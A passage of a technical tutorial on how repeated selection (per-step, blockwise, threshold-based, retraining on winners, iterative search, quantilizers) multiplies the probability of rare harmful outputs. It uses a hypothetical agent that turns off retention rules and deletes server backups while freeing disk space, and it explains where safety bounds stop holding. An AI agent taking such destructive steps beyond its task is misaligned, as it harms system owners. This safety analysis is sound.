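The factor-of-n bound applies when a program draws n complete outputs from one fixed distribution and selects once. Many programs select repeatedly, whether after every step of a task, after training the model on the selected outputs, or after showing the model its best earlier drafts. The factors from separate selections can multiply, so the total can be very large even when n is small.

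### Choosing at every step

Suppose an agent frees disk space on a test server by running 20 commands. A program can run the whole task four times and keep the best complete run, or *trajectory*, which makes no trajectory more than 4 times as likely. It can instead draw four candidates for each command in turn and keep the one with the highest score before moving to the next. Both methods generate 80 commands, but selection at every step can make a trajectory up to 4^20 (about 1.1 trillion) times as likely.

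The proof extends the earlier count. Suppose the program drew every command it could need in advance, with four first commands, four second commands to follow each of those, and so on. This gives a tree with 4^20 complete paths. A path picked by position alone, such as the third branch at every step, follows the base distribution because no score has affected it. The program always returns one of these paths, so by the union bound it returns a harmful one with probability at most 4^20 times p. In practice it generates only the branches it visits, which saves computation but doesn't change the bound.

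Choosing among whole runs uses 2 bits of selection, and choosing at all 20 steps uses 40.

Few trajectories come close to the limit, because a command that the agent already picks half the time can at most double in probability. But a long chain of such commands can become much more likely. Suppose a destructive run consists of 20 commands, and the agent picks each one half the time, given the commands before it. The base probability of the run is about one in a million, and best-of-4 over whole runs raises it to at most four in a million. If a scorer instead scores the destructive command highest at every step, best-of-4 at each step picks that command 93.75% of the time, and the whole run happens 27.5% of the time. Reaching 27.5% by choosing among complete runs would take about 340,000 of them.

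The same arithmetic weakens the argument that long harmful plans must be rare. In the earlier example, a plan of 20 independent steps, each with a probability of one in ten, appeared once in 10^20 texts. If the scorer favors the plan at every step, selecting at each step produces the whole plan 1.7% of the time with best-of-16 and 98% of the time with best-of-64. Best-of-64 over complete plans would produce it less than once in 10^18 tries.

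### Harm in one command and harm in a chain

Step-by-step selection is no worse than choosing among whole runs if a single command does all the harm. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, and at each step the chance that its next command deletes the backups is one in a million, whatever it has done before. The chance that a full run deletes the backups is then about 20 in a million, and best-of-4 over whole runs raises it to at most 80 in a million. Best-of-4 at each step raises the chance to at most four in a million per step, which also adds up to at most 80 in a million over the run. In general, the ceiling is the number of steps times n times the chance per step.

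This fails if earlier commands can make the harmful one more likely. Suppose the agent must turn off a retention rule and unlock the storage volume before it can delete the backups, and each of these three commands is rare. Selection can then multiply the chance of each command by 4, making the sequence up to 64 times as likely. Harm that needs k rare commands can become up to n^k times as likely, which is about a million times for n = 4 and k = 10.

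Whether amplification reaches 64 depends on how the scorer ranks the first two commands. A scorer that counts only the gigabytes freed so far gives them no advantage, and may well rank a command that frees some space at once above them. Selection then amplifies only the deletion itself, by a factor of 4 at most. A scorer that predicts how much space the whole run will free could favor unlocking the volume from the start. Predicting further ahead improves selection on ordinary tasks, but it can also lead to more damage.

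### Selecting block by block

Programs can also apply this method to text, which requires the same kind of foresight. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) trains a *prefix scorer*, which rates an unfinished reply. In *blockwise best-of-n*, the program draws n short continuations, keeps the one the scorer rates highest, and repeats until the reply ends. The paper's illustration uses four continuations of four tokens each. For the same n, this method generates about as much text as ordinary best-of-n, but it can fix the first words after one block instead of a whole reply.

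Beirami and colleagues extend their bound on KL divergence to this method. The logarithm of a reply's amplification factor is the sum of the logarithms for its blocks. Each block adds at most log n − (n−1)/n on average, so the KL divergence is at most that amount times the expected number of blocks. Their proof works for any scorer of partial text, including a bad one.

The table applies this to a 256-token reply with n = 4. In every row, the program generates 1,024 tokens.

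| Tokens per block | Choices per reply | Largest amplification factor | Limit on KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1 | 4 | 0.64 nats |
| 64 | 4 | 256 | 2.5 nats |
| 16 | 16 | 4.3 billion | 10.2 nats |
| 4 | 64 | 3 × 10^38 | 40.7 nats |

From the first row to the third, the limit on KL divergence grows 16-fold, while the limit on amplification grows about a billion-fold. The third row's KL limit, 10.2 nats, is close to the smaller of the two budgets that Cohen and colleagues gave their agents for a conversation of the same length.

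Blockwise selection is attractive because it uses samples more efficiently. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) tested it on 1,024 prompts, with 256-token replies and 16-token blocks. Blockwise selection with n = 4 achieved a higher worst-case reward (the lowest score across several objectives) than ordinary best-of-16, while sampling a quarter as much text. Beirami and colleagues similarly report that blockwise selection generally reaches a comparable trade-off between reward and KL divergence with an n about ten times smaller.

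The limit on amplification is 4.3 billion for blockwise selection and 16 for ordinary best-of-16, though a developer who compares the two methods by n alone could conclude that the blockwise version is more cautious. A harmful reply with a base probability of one in a trillion could reach a probability of at most 0.4% under blockwise selection and 16 in a trillion under best-of-16. The experiment measured only reward, so it doesn't show how close selection comes to these limits.

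A low limit on the total factor leaves little room for selection at each step. If a developer wants a total factor of at most 100 over 20 steps, each step can have a factor of only 1.26. A quantilizer with that limit discards the lowest-scoring fifth of candidates at each step, while one that selects once among whole runs could keep only the top 1%. Picking at random among the top few candidates lowers the factor per step, but the factors still multiply. The developer could instead select at only three of the 20 steps with n = 4, for a total factor of 64, and let the agent act normally at the others.

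The controlled-decoding paper also describes a version that adjusts every token's probability according to the prefix scorer. That version has no n, so the weight the program gives the scores limits the amplification.

### Drawing until a draft passes

Some programs, like the threshold program in the comparison of KL limits, keep drawing drafts until one reaches a passing score instead of drawing a set number. Beirami and colleagues call this method *rewind-and-repeat*. If each draft passes with probability w, the amplification factor is 1/w. This is also the average number of drafts drawn, and it is not set in advance.

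The factor can also differ greatly between prompts. Suppose a script passes if it frees 40 gigabytes. On a cluttered server, one script in ten passes, and the factor is 10. On a recently cleaned server, the only scripts that free 40 gigabytes may be those that delete the backups. If they are one in a million, the program draws about a million scripts and always returns a destructive one. Best-of-100 would return one at most once in 10,000 requests.

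At the price assumed earlier, a million drafts cost about $2,000, so someone would probably notice. But reaching a threshold that one draft in 1,000 passes costs about $2 and allows amplification by a factor of 1,000. Capping the number of draws restores the factor-of-n bound, whether the program returns nothing or its best draft at the cap.

For programs without a cap, the number of draws is useful to record. Beirami and colleagues prove that if the program accepts draft number M, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M−1) is an unbiased estimate of log(1/w), the logarithm of the factor for that prompt. Averaging this estimate over many requests can hide a dangerous prompt. If 999 requests have w = 0.1 and one has w = 10^−6, the average logarithm is about 2.31, compared with 2.30 without that request. The largest number of draws on any request would be a better warning sign.

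Rewind-and-repeat also matters in practice, because Beirami and colleagues find that it raises the reward more than best-of-n does for a given amount of computation, although best-of-n achieves a higher reward at the same KL divergence. If a program applies a threshold to each block of a reply, the blocks' factors of 1/w also multiply.

### Training on the winners and selecting again

Selection can also continue across training rounds. Meta trained Llama 2 partly on best-of-n outputs, as Beirami and colleagues note. Several groups have since trained models to imitate best-of-n, and one of them did so repeatedly. In repeated training, each round starts from a model that already reflects the previous selection.

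If training copied the selected distribution exactly, three rounds of best-of-16 with the same scorer would produce the same distribution as best-of-4,096 from the original model. After one round, the chance that an output's original score quantile lies below t is t^16. The second round's sixteen draws all lie below t with probability (t^16)^16, or t^256, and a third round gives t^4,096. The three rounds take 48 drafts per prompt, plus the compute for training. If the scorer changes between rounds, the limit on amplification is still 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096.

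The backup script has a base probability of one in a million, so its exact ceiling is 0.41% after three such rounds and 65% after five. Ten rounds allow a factor of 16^10, the same 1.1 trillion as in the 20-step example.

Real training doesn't exactly copy the distribution of selected outputs, so no bound carries over from one round to the next. Suppose a model writes a backup-deleting script once in a million requests. Best-of-16 then returns one at most 16 times in a million. Even at that maximum rate, if the developer trains on the winners for 10,000 requests, there is about an 85% chance that the training data contains no such script. The model's new probability of writing one then depends on how it generalizes from the other scripts. It might learn to prefer short, tidy commands and delete backups less often than before, or it might learn to free space by any available means and delete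 them on one request in 50. The second outcome would be 20,000 times the original rate after a single round of best-of-16.

As with reinforcement learning, the bound then applies only relative to the new model. A clean test of the original model doesn't limit the new model's harm rate, so the developer has to repeat the test after each round.

### Searches that build on earlier winners

A program can reuse the outputs it selects by putting them in the next prompt, without training the model on them, as DeepMind's AlphaEvolve does. Later samples then no longer come from the model's distribution for the original request, so the factor-of-n bound doesn't cover the search as a whole.

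For example, suppose that one in 100 of the disk-cleaning scripts a model writes deletes old snapshots (partial backups), and one in a million deletes all the backups. If the model is shown a script that deletes snapshots and is asked to improve it, one in 100 of its new scripts deletes all the backups. The scorer counts gigabytes freed, so deleting snapshots scores higher than clearing temporary files, and deleting all the backups scores higher than either.

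With 100 drafts from the original prompt, the program returns a script that deletes everything at most 0.01% of the time. The same 100 drafts can instead be split into two rounds of 50, with the winner of the first round included in the prompt for the second. A batch of 50 has a 39.5% chance of containing a one-in-100 script, so both rounds succeed 15.6% of the time, about 1,500 times the ceiling for a single batch of 100.

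The factor-of-n bound holds within each round, relative to the model's output distribution given that round's prompt. To bound the whole search, we use the output of the same program with randomly picked winners as the base distribution. In the example, a random winner deletes snapshots 1% of the time, and the script that follows such a winner deletes everything 1% of the time, so the base probability is about one in 10,000. Selecting among 50 drafts in each of two rounds can multiply that by at most 50 × 50, to 25%, which is consistent with the 15.6%.

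A developer can estimate this base probability by running the search with random winners and counting the harmful results. Testing the plain model on the original prompt would have found a rate of only one in a million and missed most of the risk. But the limit soon becomes useless as the number of rounds grows. A search with 200 rounds of ten drafts uses only 2,000 samples, but its limit is a factor of 10^200. If the program also chooses which of its earlier winners to show the model, that choice raises the limit further.

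The same reasoning covers an agent that reads an error message and tries again. Its later attempts depend on its earlier ones and on the server's responses, so the right comparison is a run in which the same agent sees the same kinds of messages, without selection among its attempts.

### Quantilizers that decide many times

The same problem arose years earlier in quantilizer theory. Taylor warned about repeated games, as MIRI mentioned when it announced her work, and a simple numerical example can illustrate her warning.

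An agent plays two games. In each, it picks a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number. The base distribution picks numbers uniformly. A quantilizer with q = 1/8 can treat the two games as one decision and pick at random from the eighth of all pairs that add up to at least 1.5. Or it can quantilize each game separately and pick both numbers from between 0.875 and 1. Only one pair in 64 has both numbers in that range. If all the hidden cost lies there, quantilizing separately gives 64 times the base distribution's expected cost, and quantilizing jointly gives 8 times.

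The separate quantilizers also score higher, averaging 1.875 against 1.667, because they select harder. A joint quantilizer with q = 1/64, which has the same limit of 64, averages 1.882. Deciding game by game therefore loses almost nothing for a given total factor, but the total here is 64, not 8.

The limit of 8 holds for repeated decisions if the hidden costs add up across games. Quantilizing then multiplies the expected cost of each game by at most 8, so the expected total also grows by at most a factor of 8, however many games there are. The single command that deletes the backups falls under this case too. Taylor pointed out that assuming costs add up can be dangerous, using a thought experiment about a trading program that buys or sells one share every minute. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the record as software.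 Buying and selling each have probability one half, so neither can become more than twice as likely in any given minute. But the million trades together could spell out a dangerous program. Adding up the costs of individual trades would give this sequence a cost at most twice that of random trading.

Separate quantilizers that judge each trade by its own profit would have no reason to write that program. The danger comes from a scorer that has access to the whole record and coordinates the trades.

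Vanessa Kosoy generalized the additive case to tasks in which the agent's actions change its situation. She used a *Markov decision process*, a model with a finite set of states in which the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state. Each state has a known reward and an unknown penalty, and both add up over time, usually with less weight on later steps. The total penalty therefore depends only on how much time the agent spends in each state, which excludes penalties that depend on the order of events.

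A *quantilal policy* is the one with the best guaranteed result when an adversary chooses the penalties, subject to a limit on their average under a reference policy. For any policy, that guaranteed result has a simple form:

expected reward − η × (the largest factor by which the policy raises the share of time spent in any state)

Here η sets the weight of the hidden penalty. The expression penalizes amplification of states rather than whole histories, so the factors no longer multiply with the number of steps. Suppose the reference policy spends one millionth of its time in states where the backups are gone. A policy that raises no state's share by more than a factor of 100 spends at most one ten-thousandth of its time there, whether the task has 20 steps or 20,000.

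Kosoy also proved that a quantilal policy need only depend on the current state and the time, rather than the whole history, and that a computer can find one in time polynomial in the size of the model. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to choose actions at random. These results require a complete table of states and transition probabilities, which nobody has for a language-model agent on a company's server. Choosing the states is also a problem in the trading example. If the states describe only prices and holdings, they leave out the hidden program. If they include the full record of trades, there are more than 2^1,000,000 of them, and limiting the time in each state amounts to limiting whole histories again.

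Individually likely actions can form an unlikely plan. A participant in the forum discussion *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* pointed out that 100 actions in a row at the 99th percentile are not a 99th-percentile policy. The base distribution would choose from its top 1% a hundred times in a row with probability 10^−200, yet an observer checking the actions one at a time would see only things a capable person might do.

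The same participant saw why people would still want such a system. Restricting an agent to a 99th-percentile plan is fine for stacking blocks, but curing cancer requires a plan that people are very unlikely to produce, and a guarantee that permits only likely plans also rules that one out. The participant thought that choosing each action with moderation might still bring some benefit that nobody understands well yet, but didn't offer a replacement for the lost bound.
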